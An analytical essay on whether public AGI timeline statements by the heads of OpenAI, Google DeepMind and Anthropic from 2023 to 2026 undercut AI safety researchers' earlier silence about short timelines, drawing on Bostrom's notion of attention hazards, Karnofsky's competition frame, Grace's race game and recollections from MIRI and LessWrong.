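# Did AI Lab Leaders' Own AGI Announcements End the Case for Safety Researchers' Silence?

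## Attention hazards and why safety researchers kept quiet about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep such systems from doing catastrophic harm, have long disagreed about when AGI will arrive. Some of those with short timelines, who thought AGI would probably come within about ten years, chose not to say so in public. They feared that a credible claim that AGI was close would draw in money and talent, start a race to build it, and leave less time to make it safe. Since 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have themselves told the public that AGI is their goal or is near, and it could be argued that the researchers' silence has prevented nothing since then. Whether that is right depends on what they hoped to prevent and whether the danger was real.

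### Bostrom's three hazards

The vocabulary for this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. He set false information aside because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious.

He distinguished several kinds within that class by what the speaker conveys to the listener. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics. A physicist who hears that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and sometimes a demonstration that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it. An attention hazard can arise even when the listener learns nothing new. The idea may have been in the open literature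 for years, and the risk comes from someone drawing attention to it. In Bostrom's example, a country that talks mostly about defending itself against viral attack tells a would-be attacker that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons.

There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker needs time and effort to find the best one. If knowledgeable people focus their concern on a handful of possibilities, the attacker can skip most of the search and start with those. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders get at identifying their own worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions become to the other side. For the same reason, he warns that talking about an idea can still do harm after the idea is public.

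He also warned that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea will infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A policy of silence about AGI therefore had to be inconspicuous, because an obvious rule against discussing arrival dates would have let outsiders infer roughly what the people following it believed.

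Bostrom did not argue in this typology that hazardous information should stay secret, and he declined to estimate how common or serious the harms are or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, later proposed speaking only of a "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm from a piece of knowledge, because otherwise the term might cover all of biology. Anyone who wanted to treat AGI timelines as an attention hazard therefore needed to explain who would hear the forecast and what that person would then do.

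### The listener who builds first

Unlike the attacker in Bostrom's example, the listeners whom safety researchers feared did not want to hurt anybody. They were investors choosing among technologies, governments choosing among research programmes, and rival laboratories, any of whom might decide to build AGI before someone else did. Like the attacker, these listeners have to search among many options. An investor can fund only a few of the speculative technologies on offer, and a respected researcher who says that one of them will work within a decade moves it up the investor's list.

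Bostrom uses the term "competitiveness hazard" for harm without malice, in which a rival gains from information and the other party loses as a result. His example is a job applicant who loses out to a better-informed one. The concept fits AGI only loosely, because a company that wins a race to an AGI it cannot control may itself be harmed, unlike the applicant who gets the job.

A warning about AGI conveys both that the technology is powerful and that rushing to build it is dangerous, and its effect depends on which message the listener takes away. Hearing that a weapon is devastating makes an attacker want it more, whereas an investor who hears that a product may destroy its owner has, on the face of it, a reason to leave it alone.

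In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, described how a warning about AI can backfire. In his example, you want a friend to care about the risks of AI, and you plan to make two points: AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and building it too fast or too carelessly could be a disaster. The friend has no reason to care about the second point without believing some version of the first, so you start with the first. But the first is also much easier to grasp. The friend accepts it before absorbing the second, says that people or countries on the right side had better get there before the others, and goes off to help build powerful AI as fast as possible.

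Karnofsky called the friend's view the competition frame, in which what matters is who leads on AI, because the leader will make the important decisions. In the caution frame, the main concern is that a furious race could leave everyone worse off, whoever wins, so the sensible steps are to slow down, build trust between rivals and check that systems are safe. People who hold the first view want more investment in the favoured country's AI industry, while those who hold the second would discourage investors from pouring in money. Karnofsky said he was drawn to both frames and expected the competition frame to win more often than it deserved. He worried most about governments, especially their national security staff, because he thought they were preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten every country.

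Some toy games by Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, help show why the missing second point matters. The simplest game in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) matches how Karnofsky's friend sees the world. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, but a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better move, because it earns nine units instead of nothing if the rival holds back, and loses one instead of ten if the rival builds.

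Grace then adds a probability, call it *p*, that any building at all ends in ruin and costs both players ten. The average payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

Grace works through the case where *p* is one half. Building alone is then worth −1, holding back together is worth 0, and each player does best to copy the other. If the rival holds back, building is the better choice only when *p* is below 45%, but if the rival builds, it remains the better choice up to 90%. She acknowledges that she made the numbers up, and human extinction would be much worse than losing ten times a research budget. Still, the model shows why a forecast could do harm if it came without an estimate of *p*. Someone who hears only "AGI is near" learns that there is a prize within reach but nothing about *p*, and will build if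 they assume it is zero.

Karnofsky's advice followed from his story. He had misgivings about spreading the message that powerful AI is important and perhaps imminent unless other messages went with it. He was also wary of saying only that AI is dangerous, since "dangerous" suggests "powerful" and may set off the same reaction. He preferred long conversations to viral posts, and he wanted people to explain how an AI system could harm the people who built it, because that gives would-be builders a reason to hesitate.

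Karnofsky admitted that giving up on public communication was tempting, but he argued against it. He also disagreed with people who thought that efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had so far done more harm than good, though he thought one could make that case. He had himself published a long series arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. He wrote that he had seen something like the friend's story happen in several significant instances but shouldn't give examples. His account carries some weight because he dealt with many people in the field, but outsiders can't check it.

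### Who kept quiet

The best-documented case of restraint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI risk. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that people had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They said that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists, the community around the online forum LessWrong, would make AI arrive sooner and therefore be more dangerous. Others, she wrote, worked hard to persuade her that she was endangering the world merely by talking openly about AI in the abstract, without discussing any new algorithm.

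The objection to Taylor's post is odd because she did not think AGI was near. She disagreed with MIRI's leadership about this, and her post would presumably have lowered expectations. If the only worry had been that outsiders might come to believe in short timelines, her estimate should have been welcome, so the objection was evidently to the topic itself. That fits the idea of an attention hazard, since a sceptical estimate also invites people to think about the question, but it shows how widely this reasoning can apply once a group adopts it.

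People spoke more freely in private. Taylor remembered that at a conference at Asilomar in early 2017, another attendee joked about a "short timelines bug" that was going around, and that a prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years off. So the belief was spreading by word of mouth within the community at about the time its members were discouraging a written estimate.

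A second case is from 2018. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a private talk hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or were something like senior advisers to it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously and demanded confidentiality about it. They said they feared that their openness would convince other actors that AI was important to get involved in, without also convincing them that the risk was high. This almost exactly matches the story Karnofsky published five years later. The contributor thought that such confidentiality had shaped much of what Open Philanthropy signalled about AI in those years.

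Both reports are recollections written years later by people who had complaints or doubts about the institutions they described, and the second does not name its speakers. They are believable partly because both give the same unusual reason for keeping quiet. They do not show that the whole field followed a rule of silence, and no one seems to have surveyed safety researchers about one.

There is broader evidence for a looser norm. Grace wrote at the end of 2022 that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular principle among people who feared extinction from AI, and that people gave a lot of thought to following it. Keeping quiet about timelines was one way to apply it. She also agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on proposing to slow AI down, but that is a different subject. She added that she had seen only part of a large community, and that things might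 have looked different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley.

MIRI has said that it adopted "closed-by-default research" years ago. Taylor, describing the policy from the inside, said that researchers worked on secret projects and were told not to ask one another about them. This secrecy is different from silence about timelines, though people sometimes confuse the two. Withholding a technical result guards against a data or idea hazard because a reader could use the result, whereas knowing when AGI might arrive doesn't help anyone build it. Someone can therefore accept secrecy about technical results and still find secrecy about timelines silly.

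Some silence about AGI had more ordinary motives than restraint. Bostrom's paper describes a signalling hazard, the risk that a serious academic who works on a subject that attracts cranks will be taken for one, and AGI was such a subject for most of the 2010s. Taylor says executives at MIRI and its sister organisation CFAR discouraged her from revealing things that would hurt the organisations' "brand". Outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher who said nothing about timelines in 2016 was protecting the world, was protecting a reputation or had no opinion.

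Many people never kept quiet. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, in 2014. Grace's AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers about when they expected human-level AI and put the answers online, and she regularly explained AI risk to Uber drivers. In 2017, Taylor's last year at MIRI, Yudkowsky argued publicly against the view that work on AGI could wait because AGI was far away, and made a public bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030. MIRI has since fully embraced publicity, and in its 2024 communications strategy it said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. At least two influential circles did hold back in 2017 and 2018, but the restraint was always partial.

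### What the early warnings set in motion

People who worried about drawing attention to AGI had some history to support them, since it got little attention in the early 2010s. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder*, reports that when Altman was pursuing the researcher Ilya Sutskever in 2014, many others were hesitant to try to build AGI. In a field that small, one persuasive person could change who worked on what.

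On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." In the full post, which Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces, Altman added that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone, and Transformer's *Book Review* of his 2025 book describes Altman as "twisting the knife".

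Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky was among the harshest critics of companies like his, and a critic who helped to start the race is easier to dismiss. Nobody could measure "more than anyone else" either, but the specific claims are better supported. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) repeats both the DeepMind introduction and Altman's credit for OpenAI, and Transformer names the backer as the investor Peter Thiel. The strongest confirmation of the introduction comes from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, even though it embarrasses them. In a passage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quoted in a LessWrong *Book Review*, they write that MIRI introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to their first major funder at a conference it had organised. They list this among effects that they now regard "with ambivalence or regret".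 On OpenAI they only report what Altman said, so that claim still rests on his word.

Fortune (2023) reports that Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI in 2015 in response to Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind the year before, because they feared that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. Their fear reflects the competition frame, although they also said that they wanted AI to benefit humanity.

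This history supports the general claim that talk about AGI, even hostile talk, can recruit people to build it. It is weaker support for keeping quiet about timelines in particular. Hassabis and Legg already meant to build AGI when they met Thiel, and the conference gave them access to money, which they might well have found through another investor. Nothing in these accounts depended on anyone having published a date. These events are also quite different from Taylor's unwritten blog post, which would have addressed forum readers who already thought about AGI constantly.

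In one respect, though, the founding of OpenAI is more worrying than Karnofsky's story. His friend hears that AI is powerful but misses the danger, which a better explanation could fix. If Altman's account is right, the people who started OpenAI had learned about AGI in part from Yudkowsky, whose whole message was the danger. They seem to have understood both points and decided that careful people had better build it first. Grace's friends made the same argument to her, saying that if the other side is going to build it anyway, and there is some small hope that it goes well, then it is worth racing. A fuller warning would not obviously deter people who reason this way, and the surest way to keep them from racing was never to interest them in AGI. In Grace's game their choice is not even a mistake, because a player who is certain that the rival will build does better to build too, so long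 as the chance of ruin is under 90%.

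## What the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said about AGI, 2023–2026

The head of an AI company can say publicly that the company is trying to build AGI, that AGI is near, or that the company knows how to build it, or can explain how to build it. These are separate disclosures, because someone may want to build AGI and expect it to take fifty years, and a company can be confident in its method while keeping it secret. Jessica Taylor's colleagues discouraged her from writing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, so the case against silence depends most on when the leaders began to say that AGI was near and how firmly they said it.

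### OpenAI

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" under Sam Altman's byline in February 2023. Altman restated the company's mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, and defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious, but said OpenAI would operate as if they were existential.

He wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He added that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow improvement. Developers seemed more likely to coordinate if AGI came soon, and there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that could let the first AGI improve very suddenly. He did not say that AGI was near, or that his colleagues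 expected it to be. But their preference might have alarmed anyone worried about a race, because a company that thinks sooner is safer has little reason to wait.

OpenAI had made this goal public years earlier. Its 2018 Charter promised to help other organisations rather than race them in the late stages of AGI development. But many more people were listening by February 2023, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts of the post, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky, who had published his worries about how people react to such messages a month earlier.

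OpenAI avoided giving dates for about three months. In May 2023, according to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AGI predictions, the company said that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability, so if OpenAI thought it possible within a decade, it must have thought the same of AGI. This was a short timeline, although OpenAI offered it only as a possibility.

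Altman made his boldest claim on 5 January 2025. In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He did not explain the method, beyond mentioning a new generation of models capable of complex reasoning and admitting that the founders had had no idea how much capital they would need. He also gave no date for AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. He predicted only that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that within the next few years everyone would see what OpenAI saw.

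Altman's claim is ambiguous. He didn't explain what he meant by the traditional understanding of AGI, and he moved straight on to superintelligence, as though AGI were the easier and less interesting target. "Know how to build" could mean that OpenAI had a complete method and needed only money and time, or that its researchers expected their current approach to succeed. The second claim is much weaker, and researchers often make it about approaches that fail.

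Altman had said something similar a few weeks earlier. Lockwood records him telling Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, in late 2024 that "we basically know what to go do". Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks after *Reflections*, amid rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman told excited fans to lower their expectations.

By autumn 2025 Altman had largely given up on the term AGI. Asked on a livestream on 28 October when AGI would happen, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, 2025). OpenAI would instead aim for something it could define, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, with an automated "research intern" by September 2026 as a step towards it. The Information credits both dates to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman was more cautious about the September 2026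 date, calling it plausible (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the automated researcher as the company's "North Star" for the next few years.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had its intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's own figures, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation by mid-August. But people still chose the research priorities, and they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI reported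 strong progress towards the 2028 target.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, joked that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". The comparison has some merit, though the new goal is narrower than AGI because an automated AI researcher would not have to be any good at law or accountancy. It is also more specific, with a target date and a defined job. Twenty months after Altman's January 2025 claim to know how to build AGI, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement with systems that do what people intend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki published an essay on the same holiday weekend in which he hoped the industry would slow down.

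### Google DeepMind

The oldest forecast in the group is from Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. In a 2011 blog post he gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In an October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed this view around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use them increasingly useful. He thought that some time in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that big things would then start to happen.

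In 2023 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, which was close to his 2011 forecast. His 2011 distribution was log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, and if its years run from 2011, the two figures he gave put the halfway point at about 2027. The 2028 date was 17 years away in 2011, which few people would call near, and five years away in 2023, so Legg's timeline became short even though he had hardly changed his forecast.

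Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made an earlier and vaguer prediction. *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023) reports that he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 2 May 2023 that AGI could be a few years off, or perhaps a decade, and that progress might even speed up. In early 2025 he expected the first forms of AGI in five to ten years, with much research still to do, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. The early end of his range had moved from a few years away to five, while Altman was growing more confident.

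Most of the gap of several years between Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts comes from their definitions of AGI. Legg told Patel that he meant a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, while Hassabis meant a system with all the complicated capabilities humans have. Legg separated the two ideas himself in an interview around the start of 2026, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" can do what most people can do, and he still gave it even odds by 2028. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and would follow three to six years later. That puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034, within the window Hassabis had given.

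In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to "building AGI that avoids severe harm" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They defined AGI as a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. They saw no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human level under the current approach. Because time might be short, they favoured safety measures that engineers could add quickly to existing training methods over ones with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready.

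Legg co-wrote the paper, but Hassabis did not. Many of the other co-authors are safety researchers. By 2025, then, a large group of safety researchers, not just executives, was publishing a short AGI timeline under the company's name and using it to explain their choice of research.

### Anthropic

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. A model that seemed like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away, and the main thing that could prevent it was a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. But he said such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or change how the economy worked, and he suspected it would not yet be dangerous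 enough to threaten human survival.

Patel also raised the worry with Amodei that Anthropic's growth was drawing more attention to the whole field. Amodei conceded that the downsides were "not zero". He argued that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, and that Google's reaction to it might matter ten times more than anything else.

Fourteen months later, in October 2024, Amodei described a far more capable machine in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it "powerful AI" because he thought "AGI" was imprecise and carried too much hype and science fiction. He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His earliest date was roughly the same as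 before, although his standard had risen from an educated conversationalist to what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Over the next year Amodei hedged less. Lockwood notes that he repeated the dates 2026 and 2027 in January 2025. The following month, in a statement after the Paris AI summit, he wrote that such systems would almost certainly exist by 2030. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) presented the essay as an attempt to wake up policymakers and the industry.

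Amodei gave probabilities a few weeks later in a second conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was 90% sure of a "country of geniuses" within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take only one to three. He said he had been most surprised since 2023 by how little the public recognised how close it was. He also recalled his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as predicting powerful AI for 2026 or perhaps 2027, but the essay gives 2026 only as the earliest date.

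Statements by Amodei that AGI is Anthropic's goal are harder to find. In the 2024 essay he complained about AI company leaders who talk as if bringing about the world after AGI were their personal mission, like prophets leading people to salvation. He wrote as though market forces would produce the technology anyway and Anthropic's job was to influence how it went. Anthropic was nonetheless training some of the most capable models in the world, and the distinction would hardly matter to a rival or an investor.

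### What they said about the method

The leaders did publicly discuss how to build AGI, mostly in terms of scale. In the notes to "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman wrote that OpenAI had not expected scaling, meaning training larger models with more data and computing power, to matter as much as it did, and that it now seemed AGI would take huge amounts of computing power. *Reflections* claimed knowledge of how to build AGI but gave readers less information about it than the 2023 post, which made no such claim.

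Legg told Patel that a system extremely good at predicting sequences, such as the next word in a text, has already solved much of the problem of building a general agent. The remaining steps he described were to add a way of searching through possible actions and a reward signal. He took the idea from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner, which cannot run on any real computer. He said language models had nothing like episodic memory, the brain's quick store for specific events, and thought they would need new architecture to get it. But he saw "relatively clear paths forward" on most of their shortcomings and no big blockers. That comes close to saying he knew how to build AGI, which Altman said more than a year later.

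When Patel asked how DeepMind was training its next models, though, Legg wouldn't say much. He said it was roughly the kind of scaling that others were doing, with some tricks of DeepMind's own.

Amodei gave the fullest list of ingredients. In the 2026 interview he went back to an internal document from 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he had argued that clever new techniques matter much less than people think. The things that do matter are:

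- the amount of computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long the training runs
- an objective that goes on working as the scale grows
- two further technical factors that keep the calculations numerically stable.

He added that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, was now showing the same steady gains from scale as the earlier stage of training on text. He was "almost certain" that this gave Anthropic a reliable path even to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

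The list contains no quantities, and Amodei has deliberately withheld them. In 2023 he declined to explain in detail why he expected data not to run out. He also said that Anthropic had design improvements that make training more efficient, which it called compute multipliers, and that it told staff about each one only if they needed to know. He compared this practice to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work, and urged other AI companies to adopt it.

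### The dates

| Date | Speaker | Wording | What the speaker meant by AGI | What it asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Altman | "could happen soon or far in the future" | AI generally smarter than humans | Goal |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Not specified | Near |
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | "could happen in two or three years" | Passes for a well-educated person for an hour | Near; outline of method |
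| Oct 2023 | Legg | "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028" | Does what people can typically do | Near; outline of method |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | Smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields | Near |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | "confident we know how to build AGI" | The "traditional" sense, not spelled out | Knows how |
| Feb 2025 | Amodei | "almost certainly no later than 2030" | A country of geniuses | Near |
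| Apr 2025 | Legg and DeepMind colleagues | "plausible that they will be developed by 2030" | 99th percentile of skilled adults, non-physical tasks | Goal; near |
| Oct 2025 | Altman | "by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher" | Declined to define it | Goal, with a date |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | "as little as 1–2 years away" | A country of geniuses | Near |

All three companies had publicly placed AGI, or something close to it, within ten years by August 2023. That is six months after "Planning for AGI and beyond", which is too early a date for the claim of nearness, and well before *Reflections*, which is too late. The 2023 statements were hedged, and Amodei's concerned a much weaker system than the one he described later, so someone who wanted a firm forecast of transformative AI from Anthropic would have had to wait until early 2025. The dates for each assertion are:

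| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is the goal | 2018, restated February 2023 | Before 2023; in a research paper, April 2025 | Never quite in those words |
| AGI is near | May 2023, as a possibility | May 2023 | August 2023 for a low bar, October 2024 for a high one |
| We know how to build it | Late 2024; in writing, January 2025 | October 2023, in the weaker form of "relatively clear paths" | Early 2026, as a "reliable path" |
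| How it is built | Scale, by February 2023; no recipe | Outline, October 2023; details withheld | Outline, August 2023, and a fuller list in early 2026; details withheld |

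## The argument that silence no longer protected anything

By August 2023 the heads of all three companies had told the public roughly what some safety researchers had avoided saying for years. If the researchers had been trying to keep attention away from AGI, it may have been pointless to go on. In four steps, the argument is:

1. Talk of AGI being near did harm only by drawing attention to it.
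2. The lab leaders had already drawn the attention of everyone who could act on it.
3. Quieter speakers cannot draw attention that louder ones have already drawn.
4. So the researchers' silence protected nothing.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. This section reconstructs it from shorter remarks, mostly LessWrong comments, and the people who made them usually claimed less.

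The conclusion follows, but only from very strong premises. The first is that talk of AGI being near does harm only by drawing attention. If it also gave rivals a clue about which method works, for example, silence could still prevent that harm however alert the audience was. "Everyone" also has to include every investor, official and rival laboratory with the means to build AGI or pay for it, because if even one finance minister hadn't noticed, silence would still protect something. Finally, the audience must be at saturation, paying so much attention already that another voice adds nothing. Having once heard that AGI was coming is not enough, because Bostrom's attention hazard can arise when an idea is already public.

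The argument doesn't settle whether silence was ever useful. Someone who thinks no investor was ever going to read a researcher's blog will accept the conclusion but object to the words "no longer", which imply that silence once protected something. People who think silence worked well in 2017 can also accept the conclusion, but they have to say when it stopped working. Their answer could vary by nearly two years, depending on whether they choose the hedged statements of 2023 or Altman's claim in January 2025 to know how to build AGI.

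### Forerunners in 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, asked in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* whether companies could already build far more powerful AI and hadn't realised it. OpenAI had recently released GPT-3, a language model that Jones thought had cost about $5 million in computing power and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and a similar amount on capital investment. By his estimate any of them could afford a model a hundred times bigger, and he expected such projects within months. He wrote that technology executives only had to stop regarding language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research".

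This is close to a standard example of an attention hazard. According to Jones, the money and the method already existed, and only the attention of a few executives was missing, which a widely read post might attract.

In a long comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that competitors could copy OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". When one reader offered to share the comment on Reddit and Hacker News, another doubted that it should get much attention, since it was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". Someone answered that executives could easily wonder for themselves why a competitor had a capability they lacked, and that OpenAI had made the evidence hard to miss by opening GPT-3 to outside developers. The objector, unconvinced, replied that carmakers could have thought at any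 time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, but had still been slow to switch.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then had to decide whether to "curate" the post, which would send it to more readers. He did, and said he had first worried about "infohazard-like risks" from promoting the idea too much. Jones asked what had changed his mind. Habryka gave several reasons:

- Open conversation about an overhang would help people coordinate. Many people in machine learning already held the view, so making it slightly rarer would achieve little, whereas a good write-up could make it common knowledge.
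- The post stressed safety more than others of its kind, and he expected that whatever replaced it would stress safety less.
- Curation mostly reached people who were already concerned about safety. The post had also spread on Hacker News and elsewhere, so "in some sense the cat is out of the bag".

Habryka's remark about the cat resembles the claim that attention already drawn can't be drawn again, but it concerned only whether to promote one post to a mostly sympathetic audience, and it didn't involve any company leader. He said that if the post was harmful, curating it wouldn't change that "very much", which is weaker than saying it would change nothing. He also named benefits of promoting the post, so he didn't treat the lack of harm as reason enough.

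Later events suggest that publicity had not yet persuaded the people who could act on the idea. The technology site Slashdot also carried Jones's post, which took it well beyond LessWrong. Yet nine months later Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and said that reality had substantially undershot his fears. Convincing the people with the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought, and he said he was not unhappy about this. According to a later comment under the post, Google Brain and DeepMind had moved "enormously" towards building larger models by 2022, but by then they had also seen two years of results. The post therefore looks less dangerous than its critics feared, but the episode also suggests that thousands of people can discuss an idea while the few with a billion dollars to spend ignore it.

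In the 2021 exchange, under Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, one commenter asked whether anyone actually believed her colleagues' reason for discouraging a post on timelines. Another replied that they "kind of" did. They thought discussion of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computing power. In their view, this research had encouraged OpenAI to scale up aggressively and had sped up progress "by a decent amount". They still guessed that public discussion did more good than harm.

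A second commenter replied that this worry made sense for someone writing on LessWrong in 2017 but not in 2021, because "the horse has left the barn." The first commenter disagreed, and a third observed that there could be more than one horse. The first commenter said most AI companies were still not taking seriously the hypothesis that making models bigger is enough to make them far more capable, so there was plenty of room for more companies to join in.

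A comment on the other side defended the horse in a different way. If the head of an AI company had not come round to scaling after GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything people had written about them, it was hard to imagine that one more LessWrong post would tip the balance. This concedes that some important people were not yet alert and says only that a forum post wouldn't reach them or persuade them. That is a more modest claim than saturation and easier to believe, but it covers only minor posts by minor authors. One comment in the thread made an explicit exception for a famous AI person or a politician who published a high-profile article saying that a focused project could build AGI today. Such an author would need to think about whether they were contributing to "a worldwide competitive sprint". (The thread also treated explaining why AGI is near as riskier than saying that it is, which is a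 separate matter.)

In 2021 people worried about what famous AI people might say, and Altman was one when he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Anyone who had thought a forum post harmless in 2021 had more reason to think so after that. But the 2021 argument that silence no longer protected anything was based on GPT-3 and the published case for scaling, and nobody in the exchange was talking about announcements by company leaders.

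Later remarks come no closer to the full argument. In early 2023, staff at an AI start-up wrote on LessWrong that AGI was coming soon and that the race to build it had already begun. Their stated reason for writing was that other people were reliably surprised to hear this, so they spoke up because the idea was not yet widely known. Around 2025, a commenter on a retracted 2022 post about short timelines thought that effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, would plausibly have been better off advocating publicly and talking about short timelines. This is a complaint that silence did harm, which could be true even if it also did some good.

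### How much one more essay adds

A simple model shows what the argument needs. The expected harm from publishing an essay about AGI's nearness is

*harm = people newly alerted × chance that each one acts × damage if they do*

where "acting" means starting or funding an effort to build AGI. Suppose that there are 100 decision-makers who could do this, and that an essay reaches 5% of those who are not yet alert. At first only 20 are alert. After the leaders' announcements, 90 are. Suppose also that a newly alerted decision-maker has a 10% chance of acting. All these numbers are invented.

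| | Before the announcements | After |
|---|---|---|
| Already alert | 20 | 90 |
| Not yet alert | 80 | 10 |
| Newly alerted by the essay | 4 | 0.5 |
| Expected number who act | 0.4 | 0.05 |

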